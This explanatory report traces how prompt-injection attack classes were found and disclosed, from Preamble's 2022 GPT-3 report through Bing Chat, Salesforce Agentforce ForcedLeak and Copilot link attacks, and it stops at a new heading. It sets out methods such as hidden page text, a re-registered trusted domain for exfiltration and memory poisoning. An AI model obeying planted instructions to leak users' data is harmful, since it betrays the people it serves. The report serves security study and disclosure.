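# How new kinds of attack on language-model applications are discovered and disclosed

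## What is an attack class, and what does it mean to disclose one?

A language-model application is a product in which a language model reads text from several sources and answers or acts through the software around it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind. Others draft documents inside an office suite, write and run code, or browse the web for their users. Since 2022, outside researchers have repeatedly found ways to turn these products against their users, often ones the makers had not foreseen.

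Some of these findings concern a single mistake in one product, while others concern an attack class, which is a family of attacks that exploit the same faulty trust assumption, whatever the product or wording. A trust assumption is something designers take for granted about the text their software handles, for example that a model will use a web page as information without following instructions in it. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately before telling the public. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, was developed for ordinary software bugs and is poorly suited to attack classes.

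### The parts of an application

The model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It cannot look anything up or send anything anywhere by itself. Ordinary software around it determines what text goes in and what happens to the text that comes out.

In an invented example, a user asks an email assistant each morning for a digest of new mail. The text the model receives for that request is its context, which the software assembles from several sources. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, lists the usual parts: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools the model may use, the output of those tools, and retrieved material such as web pages, emails and support tickets.

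The mailbox is the assistant's connected data, the store from which the software fetches material. The assistant's memory is a set of notes, such as the user's preference for short digests, that the software keeps and inserts into later conversations. Tools are functions, such as searching the mailbox or sending a reply, that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format, which the software then carries out. An application that takes actions through tools is an agent. The interface displays the output. Many interfaces also turn web addresses into links and load images from the internet, so displaying an answer can send a request to someone else's server.

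### One sequence of tokens

When the user asks for the digest, the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of every new message into a single sequence of tokens. As Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, models are useful because they follow instructions in human language, but they cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from.

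SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and it has a remedy. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database executes it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so the database can never run that input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no place for such a barrier. A model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, with no internal distinction between data and instructions.

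Developers try to supply the missing distinction by putting markers around untrusted text, training models to give the developer's instructions priority, and running detectors over incoming material. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark, and the trained priority is a tendency that clever wording may overcome. Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison summarised in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, found that models infer the source of text partly from its style and not only from the markers around it.

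### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is an attack in which the model follows instructions in text that the application should treat as data. Willison named it in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. For example, a translation service should translate whatever its user enters, and the attack succeeds if the model follows instructions in that text instead of translating them.

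Indirect prompt injection arrives through content that the model retrieves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker with no access to the application could affect someone else's session by placing text where the model was likely to find it, on a public page or in an email. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's program.

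A jailbreak is an attempt, normally by the user, to get a model to produce output that its maker trained it to refuse. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. Willison complains that many developers confuse the two, and that those who do often dismiss prompt injection as irrelevant to them because they consider a rude or embarrassing answer the model maker's problem.

The literature doesn't always follow these definitions. Greshake and colleagues also count a user's attempts to get round content restrictions as prompt injection. The non-profit MITRE maintains a public catalogue of weakness types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Its entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, warns that indirect injection and jailbreaking may have different root causes and so may belong under other entries. Two counts of "prompt injection" flaws may therefore cover different things.

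### Class, instance and bypass

Suppose a researcher sends the email assistant a message whose text makes it leave another message out of the digest. This is an instance, a single attack shown to work on one product. Its class, indirect prompt injection, includes every attack that exploits the assumption that the body of an incoming message is only material to summarise. If another company's assistant follows instructions in the calendar invitations it reads, that is another instance of the class, even if the two companies share no code.

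The vendor then ships a filter that checks incoming mail for suspicious text. The researcher rewords the message, and the assistant drops the other email again. This is a bypass, an attack that works again after the vendor ships a defence against its class.

A 2026 case went through all of these stages. The Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy found that Microsoft's Copilot for Word could obey hidden text in a document that a user had supplied only as source material. Copilot could also copy that text into the new document, which could then spread it further. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Måløy reported the instance on 6 March. In early April Microsoft released a new editing feature that blocked the original wording, but a reworded version got through, and Microsoft opened a second case. Microsoft moved the product to a newer model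 on 14 July, and by the next day Måløy had a working attack again. Each change blocked a particular text without fixing the broken assumption about source documents, and Willison noted at publication that no mitigation covered the full class.

Public records of software vulnerabilities also separate classes from instances. A CVE identifies one specific vulnerability, and the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product. Types of weakness have CWE numbers, and one vulnerability can fall under several types. For example, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes a flaw that Amazon fixed in its coding service Kiro Web in autumn 2026 under both prompt injection and the much older category of operating-system command injection.

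### The lethal trifecta

The harm an instance does depends on what the application can reach. Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal, or exfiltrate, data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

The email assistant has the whole combination if it can also send replies. The mailbox holds private data, anyone who knows the address can put untrusted content into it, and the reply tool sends text to the outside world. If the model follows instructions in an attacker's message, it can use the reply tool to send out private information from the user's other mail. This can happen without a stolen password and while every component works as designed.

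The theft fails if any one of the three parts is missing. An assistant that reads only a public mailing list has no secrets to reveal. If it reads only notes that its owner wrote, the attacker's text never enters the context. An assistant that can show a digest on the screen but cannot send mail, load remote images or open web addresses may still obey the attacker, but it cannot send the data out. The digest may well be false or incomplete, because prompt injection can have effects other than theft, which the trifecta does not describe. Måløy's demonstration, for example, halved the financial figures in a report, which did not require sending any data out.

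Vendors mostly choose to block the routes by which data can leave, since an email assistant that reads no mail from strangers is of little use. Willison listed 17 products in which researchers had shown data exfiltration between April 2023 and June 2025, and wrote that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually in this way. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that applies the same idea across ChatGPT. The setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode and some other features. OpenAI says that injected text can still reach the model and distort an answer, and that the setting does not guarantee against leaks.

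That last caution has some basis, because it is easy to overlook a way for data to leave. Anthropic had restricted which web addresses its Claude chat assistant could open, to prevent exfiltration, but the assistant could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had extracted a user's name, home city and employer through that gap. Anthropic closed it by blocking the assistant from following such links. The logic of the trifecta is sound, but it protects users only when designers have really removed one of the three parts.

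### How researchers and vendors normally disclose a flaw

Suppose the email assistant also has an ordinary bug that makes its server keep accepting a login after the user has signed out. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes what should happen next. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has long acted as a go-between for researchers and vendors.

The researcher reports the bug privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator if necessary. The vendor then triages the report, checking that the bug is real and deciding how to prioritize it. Engineers write and test a fix. Until it is ready, both sides keep the flaw from the public, which is called an embargo. The vendor and researcher then publish advisories, and customers install the update. If the service runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can install the update itself.

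The CVE identifier normally appears with the advisory, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program assign the identifiers, and the vendor of the affected product usually has the first opportunity to do so. OpenAI (2025) assigns them for flaws that outsiders report in its products. Under the CVE Program's rules, the identifier belongs to the vulnerability, and the assigning organisation should issue one whether or not a fix exists. The programme does not prescribe a disclosure policy, so the length of the embargo depends on custom and negotiation.

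For years the customary disclosure deadline was 90 days. From 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave vendors up to 90 days to produce a fix and users a further 30 to install it. It dropped this policy in November 2026. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that AI has made it faster to find flaws and more likely that several parties will find the same one, and that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the extra 30 days protect nobody. Project Zero will now publish flaws after 90 days whether or not a patch exists (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). The deadline will shrink to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability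 disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a cut from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between two older positions described in CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* Under full disclosure, the researcher publishes everything, including a working demonstration, after giving the vendor a day's notice or less. Supporters argue that customers deserve to know about defects in what they use and can then press the vendor to act. Under non-disclosure, the details stay private, sometimes because a contract requires it. This protects the vendor's secrets but leaves users unable to take precautions if someone else finds the flaw. CERT/CC favours coordination because users should learn of the problem, but publishing before a remedy exists exposes them to attack. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher may still publish if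 the vendor has not responded by the end of the proposed period.

Researchers can also limit what they publish. Måløy gave Microsoft 144 days, then described how the Word attack worked and withheld the exact wording.

### When the flaw is a class

This process works well for the login bug. One vendor receives the report and fixes the faulty code. The attack then fails on every updated copy, and the embargo has served its purpose. The discovery that email assistants in general obey text in incoming mail is a different kind of finding, and it causes problems at almost every step of the process.

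The researcher must first work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields and sorted flaws into incompatible categories. Organisations that receive a report do not pass it on to others by default, so a researcher whose finding affects many products has to report it to each developer separately, and each additional recipient makes the embargo harder to keep.

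It can also be unclear how many vulnerabilities a researcher has found. The CVE Program tells its assigners to ask whether flaws are "independently fixable". Products that share the vulnerable code share one identifier, and other products should get separate ones. When a product is vulnerable because it relies on another product's functionality, each vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that functionality. If there isn't, a single identifier covers them all. Applying this rule to applications built on a language model means deciding whether there is a secure way to use the model, which security researchers dispute. NVIDIA argues that identifiers belong in most cases to the applications and frameworks around a model, not to the model. Bypasses are also hard to classify, because under the programme's rules getting past an inherently imperfect detector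 should not usually count as a vulnerability, but what remains after an incomplete fix may count as a new one. Vendors also set their own rules about which reports to accept.

Fixing an attack class is the hardest part. David C thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and advises them to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds. Even SQL injection, which has a complete fix, caused a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare on websites.

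Models have become harder to deceive. Anthropic commissioned a test from the firm Trajectory Labs with 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in the coding agent Claude Code, which was running in a mode where a separate model checks each action. Willison, who recorded the result in August 2026, wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on the same mode that worked about 80% of the time. It exploited the agent's trust in the environment where it ran code. A reader pointed out to Willison that this was not really prompt injection, because the model had obeyed no planted instruction. So a good result against one class of attack, even in an honest test, may be weak evidence that a system resists related classes.

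An embargo normally ends with a patch, but a class like this may never have a complete one, so a researcher who waits for it could wait indefinitely. Publishing without one, however, tells attackers about a weakness they could use against every product that shares it. Måløy published while the Word flaw was still open, reasoning that organisations could then at least take precautions, and that silence would have left them just as exposed.

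## How did the first attack classes come to light?

Prompt injection became widely known in September 2022, when most of the products exposed to it were small programs built on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI sold access to. One company had known about it since May. A paper described indirect prompt injection in February 2023, before its authors had been able to try the best-known product the attack would affect.

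### A private report and an overlooked paper

In early May 2022, staff at Preamble, an AI security company, were testing GPT-3 when they found that a suitably worded input could override the instructions they had given the model. In one test, they asked it to label a list of sentences true or false, then added a line dictating the label for one of them, and the model followed that line. This meant developers could not safely assume that the model would treat everything in such a list as material to label.

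Preamble wrote to OpenAI about prompt injection on 3 May, the day of the discovery, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, and Preamble sent more examples on 4 May. An older version of the page adds that Preamble sent ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May. Neither version records any response from OpenAI beyond the acknowledgement.

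In Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), its chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, recalls naming the flaw "command injection" in a patent application, after the older attack in which a program runs a user's input as a system command. He describes a remedy that sorted tokens into trusted and untrusted, so that the model would not carry out commands in a user's data. Preamble kept its exact methods private because the attack was so simple and worked so well.

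McHugh also argues that OpenAI created the conditions for the flaw in January 2022 by releasing InstructGPT, a set of models trained to follow instructions. Earlier models only continued whatever text they received, so there was little for an attacker to override. OpenAI warned at the time that the new models might be easier to misuse if someone instructed them to produce unsafe output, but its warning did not mention instructions hidden in material the models were supposed to process.

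Preamble kept the flaw secret for about four months. On 5 September 2022, Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) disclosed it in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, which also gave the general form of the attack. Most of them, including McHugh, worked at Preamble. They wrote 40 test prompts and tried them on GPT-3 and three smaller models of the BERT family. In their GPT-3 example, the attacker's label scored nearly 14 percentage points higher than the correct one. The attack succeeded 42.5% of the time on BERT and 67.5% on the other two smaller models. Those three models fill in blanked-out words and were not trained to follow instructions, so their errors may have had a different cause.

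Branch and colleagues claimed to be the first to identify a major security vulnerability in the public version of GPT-3, and said they had reported it to OpenAI. But they presented it as an example of adversarial inputs, which in machine learning are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Much of their analysis compared measures of text similarity. A developer building a translation service on GPT-3 could easily have read the abstract without realising that the service was at risk.

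### Goodside's examples and Willison's name

About a week later Riley Goodside, then a data scientist at Copy.ai, posted some examples on Twitter that any developer could understand. He asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to produce something else, and GPT-3 followed that instruction. It still followed it when Goodside added a warning to his own instructions that the text might contain tricks.

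Willison (2022) responded on 12 September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He dated Goodside's posts to the day before, but the copy of the first post in the AI Incident Database's *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks* is dated 12 September, probably because of time zones. Willison argued that Goodside's posts showed a security flaw and not just a curiosity, because companies were already selling software that joined their own instructions to a customer's text. He proposed the name "prompt injection" and showed that the same trick could make a model reveal its developer's instructions, which a start-up might regard as its main asset.

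People proposed defences almost at once, and others quickly broke them. Goodside suggested a stricter format that put the user's text in quotation marks, and Brian Mastenbrook soon found an input that defeated it. Others suggested asking a second model to check for attacks, but Marco Buono showed that an attacker could write instructions for the checker too. Willison hoped for an interface that took instructions and data separately, as parameterised queries do for databases. But Niel Thiart pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for the two, and that it was also vulnerable. In April 2023 Willison added a note to his post saying that this kind of solution looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models then available.

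The first public attack on a working product came on 15 September. Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs, ran a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply cheerfully to tweets about remote work. Its makers had assumed that the bot would treat tweets only as text to reply to. Users found that it also followed instructions in tweets, and they got it to reveal its own instructions, accuse a US senator of being a serial killer and threaten the president. According to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), hundreds of people tried the attack before the bot shut down. The harm was mostly embarrassment because the bot had no private data to leak.

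The next day Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that his amusement was turning to concern. He knew how to prevent SQL injection but not prompt injection. A filter that stopped 99% of prompt injections would only delay an attacker, and each new model version might interpret the same text differently. The attack on the bot had also spread easily, because people with no programming skill could copy a working example and change a few words.

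### Competing claims to the discovery

Preamble published its May correspondence on 22 September and called this "declassifying" the disclosure, though its own paper had described the attack 17 days earlier. On 23 September, Jon Cefalu of Preamble commented on a post about prompt injection by the security writer Schneier (2022). Cefalu claimed to have discovered the problem first, and gave the recent news and the use of the attack "in the wild" as reasons for releasing the report.

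By then, The Register's *GPT-3 'prompt injection' attack causes bot bad manners* (2022) had named Goodside as the discoverer. Ars Technica did too at first, in wording that survives in an excerpt on Slashdot. The later version of the Ars Technica article puts Preamble's paper first, then credits Goodside with bringing the issue wide attention and Willison with naming it. In December, Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), an article for the security firm NCC Group, gave a third account, in which Cefalu reported the flaw in May and it stayed private until Goodside released it. This account leaves out the paper of 5 September, and it could suggest that Goodside made someone else's secret public, for which there is no evidence.

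The corrected Ars Technica version fits the dates best. Preamble has the earliest documented report and the earliest paper. It has a commercial interest in being first, because it sells protection against prompt injection and has sought patents on defences, but the paper's date does not depend on the company's own account. Goodside found examples that made the problem obvious. Willison named it prompt injection, as McHugh accepts, and recognised that the flaw was common to a whole way of building software.

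### Moving the attacker out of the user's seat

In all of these examples, the attacker typed the text into the application or tweeted it at the bot. By early 2023, companies were connecting models to search engines and other sources of text. Microsoft announced a new version of Bing with a chat assistant on 7 February, and an early incident hinted that text the assistant found online could also affect its behavior. When someone asked Bing Chat to look up a user who had written a critical post about it, the assistant read the post and its replies became hostile.

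On 23 February, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues asked in *More than you've asked for* (2023) what would happen if somebody did this on purpose. This was the first version of the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, and it had much thinner evidence than the version people now usually cite. Abdelnabi explained why in CyberWire's podcast *A dark side to LLMs* (2023), recorded about six weeks later. Neither Bing Chat nor a programming interface for ChatGPT was yet available to the group in Germany, and they did all the experiments and wrote the paper in a week.

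They therefore built a synthetic application, a chat program running on a GPT-3 model that could apparently search the web, read the page a user had open, look through an address book and send email. None of these tools touched a real system. Each returned material that the researchers had prepared, such as a copy of a Wikipedia article with an instruction hidden in it. In this setting they showed that planted text could:

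- redirect the model even when it made up only 1.8% of the text in front of it;
- make the model fetch further orders from an attacker's server;
- survive in the program's memory and take effect again in a later session;
- spread by email to everyone in the address book.

An attempt to get users to reveal their names was less successful, because the model often did not follow the planted instructions until the researchers changed their approach. The model also tended to stray from the attacker's goal in longer conversations.

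GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, was the only commercial product in the first version that drew on other files by itself. Text in one open file could change Copilot's suggestions in another, but the effect was much weaker in larger projects. To imitate retrieval, the researchers also pasted an article containing a planted instruction into ChatGPT. They acknowledged that they could not check whether current products in general were vulnerable.

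### From the synthetic application to Bing Chat

The group soon got access to Bing Chat and published a demonstration, which Willison linked to on 1 March in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*. Microsoft's Edge browser could show the assistant in a sidebar and let it read whatever page was open. Greshake prepared a page with text too small for a person to see, which made the assistant try to trick the user into revealing personal details and pass them to an attacker. The user only had to chat with the assistant while the page was open, even if the chat was about something else.

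The researchers had expected this to be harder. Abdelnabi said most of the attacks worked far better on Bing Chat, which ran on the newer GPT-4, than on the GPT-3 model. Bing Chat cut off users who typed a known jailbreak but did not apply the same check to text from a web page. The final paper, which Greshake and colleagues published in November 2023, added attacks on Bing Chat that produced false summaries, hid particular news sources, promoted fraudulent links or slowed the assistant until it gave no answer.

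These tests used Microsoft's live service, but the pages were files on the researchers' own computers. The researchers chose not to plant instructions on the public web, where other people's assistants might have read them, so they had not shown that Bing's search would find a planted page and pass its text to the model. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) provides limited evidence of this. It reports that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan added a line in white text to his public biography, asking Bing to include the word "cow". The system later wrote a biography of him that mentioned cows.

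| Setting | What was real | What the experimenter supplied | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic applications | OpenAI's models | Tools, mailbox and web pages | Data theft, remote control, lasting infection of memory, spread by email |
| GitHub Copilot | The product | Code files | Altered code suggestions, less reliably in large projects |
| Bing Chat in the Edge sidebar | The product | A local web page | Data theft, fraud, false summaries, loss of service |
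| Narayanan's biography | The product and a public web page | One harmless hidden sentence | A changed answer |

The most alarming results, on self-spreading email, therefore came from the least realistic setting. The researchers gave no success rates for Bing Chat because they found it hard to measure attacks that unfolded over a conversation. They did report that their planted texts often worked on the first attempt. This work showed that the assumption about retrieved text was false in a real product, but not how often an attacker would succeed.

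### Whom the researchers told, and what they predicted

Members of the group presented the work at Black Hat, a large US security conference, in the summer of 2023. Their slides, *Compromising LLMs*, by Greshake, Endres and colleagues, explain the order of events. The group made this class of attack public in the first version of its paper, before it had any particular vendor's flaw to report, because the attacks were still speculative and had been tested only in its own set-up. Once the group realised that the attacks worked on Bing Chat, it informed OpenAI, Microsoft and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

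It is unclear how Microsoft responded. According to Greshake's demonstration page, Bing Chat would no longer read pages hosted on GitHub's free web service, where the demonstration was hosted. If this was a response to the finding, it blocked one location and left the assumption about web pages in place. The researchers were unsure whether they had found a new vulnerability, since it was already well known that prompts could steer a model. They had found a new way to deliver the prompt, and they published it hoping others would work on defences.

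In a talk at Black Hat, researchers showed attacks on Bing Chat, Copilot and ChatGPT, which by then could browse the web and use plugins. Some of the examples came from Johann Rehberger, who was finding such attacks himself. The researchers predicted worms that would spread from one assistant to another, networks of hijacked assistants under remote control, and instructions hidden in images.

Data theft was no longer just a prediction by then. In February the group had tried it only on the synthetic application, but the talk included it among the demonstrations on real products, in a form that needed no click from the user as well as others. That year Rehberger also found a way to leak data from Bing Chat, described in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, and Microsoft fixed it. Worms have taken longer to get past prediction. In 2026 Måløy demonstrated something close to what the group had described,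 using hidden text in Word that copied itself into new documents, but this was also a researcher's demonstration rather than an outbreak.

The last slide read, "There is no mitigation, and there can be no mitigation." The group's evidence did not support a claim that strong, and in their paper they wrote only that a foolproof solution was hard to imagine. The talk itself listed approaches such as retraining models and restricting what they can access, and restricting access does limit the damage. The slide is more convincing if it means that nothing would make a model reliably ignore planted instructions, which nobody has yet shown to be wrong.

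### Secrecy, rediscovery and the value of a name

Preamble's private report had not led to an effective fix by September, when Goodside tried GPT-3 and found it still vulnerable. A customary 90-day deadline would have expired about six weeks earlier. OpenAI may have worked on the problem without saying so.

Publication drew more people to the problem but did not produce a fix either. By November, Perez and Ribeiro had released a tool for testing models against prompt injection, described in *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022). Before the end of the year, Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen at New York University had used it to test a defence, which they later described in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025). They put markers around the user's text and trained three of the smaller GPT-3 models to ignore instructions inside them. Before the training, attempts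 to hijack the models' task succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time; afterwards, none did. The largest GPT-3 model was too expensive for them to train, and they acknowledge that later research exposed the limits of such defences. A private report to one company could not have prompted this work, but the problem outlasted both private reporting and publication, so the case is better evidence of how hard the problem is than of the effects of secrecy.

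Secrecy did not harm users much in this case either. McHugh points out that the models of 2022 had no access to company databases or to other people's computers. Earlier publication might have warned Remoteli.io, but the bot was still running unprotected ten days after Preamble's paper and three or four days after Goodside's posts. Judging the wider argument over secrecy requires cases in which more was at stake.

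Both flaws seem to have been easy to find. Goodside found the first one about four months after Preamble did. He posted about it a week after Preamble's paper came out, so the dates alone cannot prove that he found it independently, but none of the accounts suggests that he had read the paper. The idea behind indirect injection also occurred to more than one person. In *Compromising LLMs using Indirect Prompt Injection*, Greshake quotes a comment by the writer Gwern Branwen that draws the same comparison with running a stranger's program. These attacks needed only ordinary access to a model and a few sentences of English. A flaw that takes months of specialised work to find might stay secret for much longer.

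The name "prompt injection" probably also helped draw attention to the flaw. Preamble had described the same flaw as "command injection" and as an adversarial example, and few people noticed. Within days of Willison's post, journalists were using "prompt injection" to explain what had happened to the Twitter bot, and Preamble used it in the title of its own disclosure. Greshake and colleagues named a new class by adding the word "indirect". When a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions, Vice could describe that as a direct prompt injection and contrast it with an indirect one.

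However, the name appeared within about a day of Goodside's examples, which were short, funny and easy to copy, so the effects of the name and the examples cannot be separated. The people who hijacked the bot needed an example to imitate more than a term. The name also had drawbacks. The comparison with SQL injection encouraged developers, Willison included, to expect a similar remedy. People can also apply a familiar label to cases it does not fit. Willison (2026) accepted his reader's objection to classifying Rehberger's attack on Claude Code as prompt injection, and called it a "confused environment attack" instead.

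## How do researchers find a new weakness in a shipped product?

Goodside needed only a few sentences of English to show that GPT-3 would follow instructions planted in its input. By 2025 many vendors had built defences around their models, such as lists of approved websites and checks on outgoing links, so a researcher also had to understand the software around the model to show real harm. Several individuals and security firms have published broadly similar accounts of how they do this.

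### The questions researchers ask

Researchers usually begin by working out what the product reads. In November 2025 the security company Tenable published seven findings about ChatGPT in *HackedGPT*, which describes the product at length before it describes any flaw. The researchers first read the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model, which mention a tool for saving memories and another for using the web. They then ran tests. In one, the user had a saved memory requesting emojis in every answer, but answers about web pages contained none. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT passes web pages to a separate model, SearchGPT, which has no access to the user's memories.

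Researchers also ask what the product can access. Ayush Paul, who found the gap in Claude's web browsing, started with this question. In *The Memory Heist* (2026), he explains that Claude's chat assistant puts a summary of recent conversations into every new one and can search the user's full history. He thought these private details could help a blackmailer or an impersonator. He found nothing wrong with the memory system itself, so he asked what could happen when the same assistant also browsed the web.

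A product that resisted a researcher's attacks may be worth testing again a few months later, because what it can reach may have changed. Connectors are add-ons that link an assistant to outside services such as Gmail or Slack. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes a study in which the security firm PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors for ChatGPT and Claude. Within six weeks, 931 of them had changed. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools to 24, four of which could destroy data.

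Paul next looked for a way to get data out. He wanted a route that would work against an ordinary user, so he ruled out experimental settings, code execution and specialised add-ons. That left web browsing, which can carry data out because opening a page sends a request to whoever runs the site.

By this stage the researcher usually runs into a defence, and looks for a rule that relies on something an outsider can influence. For example, a vendor may let its assistant load images only from approved domains, so the researcher checks who controls each domain and whether a stranger can store anything there. The rule may work as its designers intended and still fail, because they were wrong about what outsiders can control.

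Finally, the researcher demonstrates the harm, normally on a test account. The personal details in Paul's server logs were his own, and Tenable planted its instructions on blogs it had written itself. This protects other people's data and gives the vendor something to reproduce. But the researcher plays both attacker and victim, and so chooses what the victim asks and which accounts are connected. The demonstration therefore proves that the attack can work, but is much weaker evidence of how often it would work on a stranger.

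### Old web flaws in new products

Researchers find some weaknesses by recognising a familiar web problem in a new setting. One example is the expired domain in Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for AI agents that work with a company's customer records. Many Salesforce customers put a form on their public website, and whatever a visitor types into it becomes a sales lead in the database. When an employee asks Agentforce about that lead, the model reads the visitor's text.

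Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, investigated this route in 2025. Its researchers first asked Agentforce a simple question that had nothing to do with sales. Agentforce answered, which suggested that it would also act on unrelated requests inside a lead. The researchers still needed a way to get data out. Salesforce's content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load material for a page, blocked images from unlisted addresses.

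One domain on Salesforce's list of trusted domains had expired. Salesforce had assumed that a domain it once controlled was still safe. Noma registered it for about $5, according to The Hacker News (2025), and showed data about leads arriving in its own server logs, as Willison notes in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma's explanation that the lapsed domain created a trusted channel for stolen data. SecurityWeek pointed out that using this domain also made the theft harder to notice, because the data appeared to be going to Salesforce.

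ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* gives the dates. Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and acknowledged it on 31 July. By 8 September it had introduced a control called Trusted URLs. This control stops agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Salesforce also took back the domain. The finding became public on 25 September under the name ForcedLeak, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

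Attackers could buy lapsed domains long before language models existed. Agentforce added a component that would follow instructions in a stranger's text to collect private records and send them to such a domain. A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* compared indirect prompt injection to cross-site scripting, an old flaw in which a website displays a stranger's text and visitors' browsers run it as code. People who have spent years looking for that kind of flaw already know which parts of a new product to suspect.

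Salesforce's repair blocked the route by which data had leaked, but attackers could still plant text through the public web form. Exactly a year after ForcedLeak became public, Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported SalesBleed, a set of flaws that let Agentforce data leak through the system computers use to look up internet addresses. According to 三村 (2026), in the Japanese news report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, the security firm Zenity Labs had started from the same form, so it needed only a new way to get data out. The attack needed no click from the user, and attackers could also make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack. Salesforce has fixed these flaws too.

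Microsoft's consumer assistant, Copilot Personal, had a different problem that web developers have long had to guard against, in which a link makes a logged-in user's browser do something the user never intended. A link to Copilot could already fill in the text box with a question, but the user still had to press Enter. Varonis, a data-security company, wanted to know whether a link could skip that step.

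Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) recounts that researchers questioned Copilot, which said that what they asked about was impossible and gave technical reasons. The researchers then asked about each reason. In one of its refusals, Copilot mentioned an undocumented parameter, a setting that can be added to the web address, and explained how Microsoft had disabled it. The researchers tried the parameter and it still worked. Varonis calls this way of questioning a product "meta-hacking".

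Anyone who clicked such a link while logged in would submit an attacker's request as their own. Microsoft had assumed that when Copilot searched a connected account, the user had asked it to. In tests, Copilot found an email containing a password in a connected Gmail inbox and sent data from the inbox to an outside server. Varonis also found that a web page could write lasting instructions into Copilot's memory when the user asked Copilot to summarize the page. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis had seen no sign of real attacks. The United Nations University lists the chain as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity score of 8.8.

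Asking a product about its flaws isn't enough to establish that one exists, because language models can invent convincing technical details. Copilot's explanation gave the researchers a lead, but it was wrong on the most important point, because the setting it described as disabled was not. The researchers needed a test to confirm the flaw. Varonis doesn't explain how information about the parameter got into the model's answer.

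The researchers also knew the product well. Windows Central (2026) reports that Varonis had told Microsoft in August 2025 about an earlier attack, Reprompt, which also relied on a link containing a question. Varonis had already reported the next attack when Microsoft patched Reprompt on 13 January 2026. Tenable had also found that ChatGPT automatically submitted questions contained in links. Varonis therefore had good reason to suspect this feature before it questioned Copilot. Varonis says the technique applies to any agent that people can talk to, but one success on a familiar product is weak evidence for that.

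### New features

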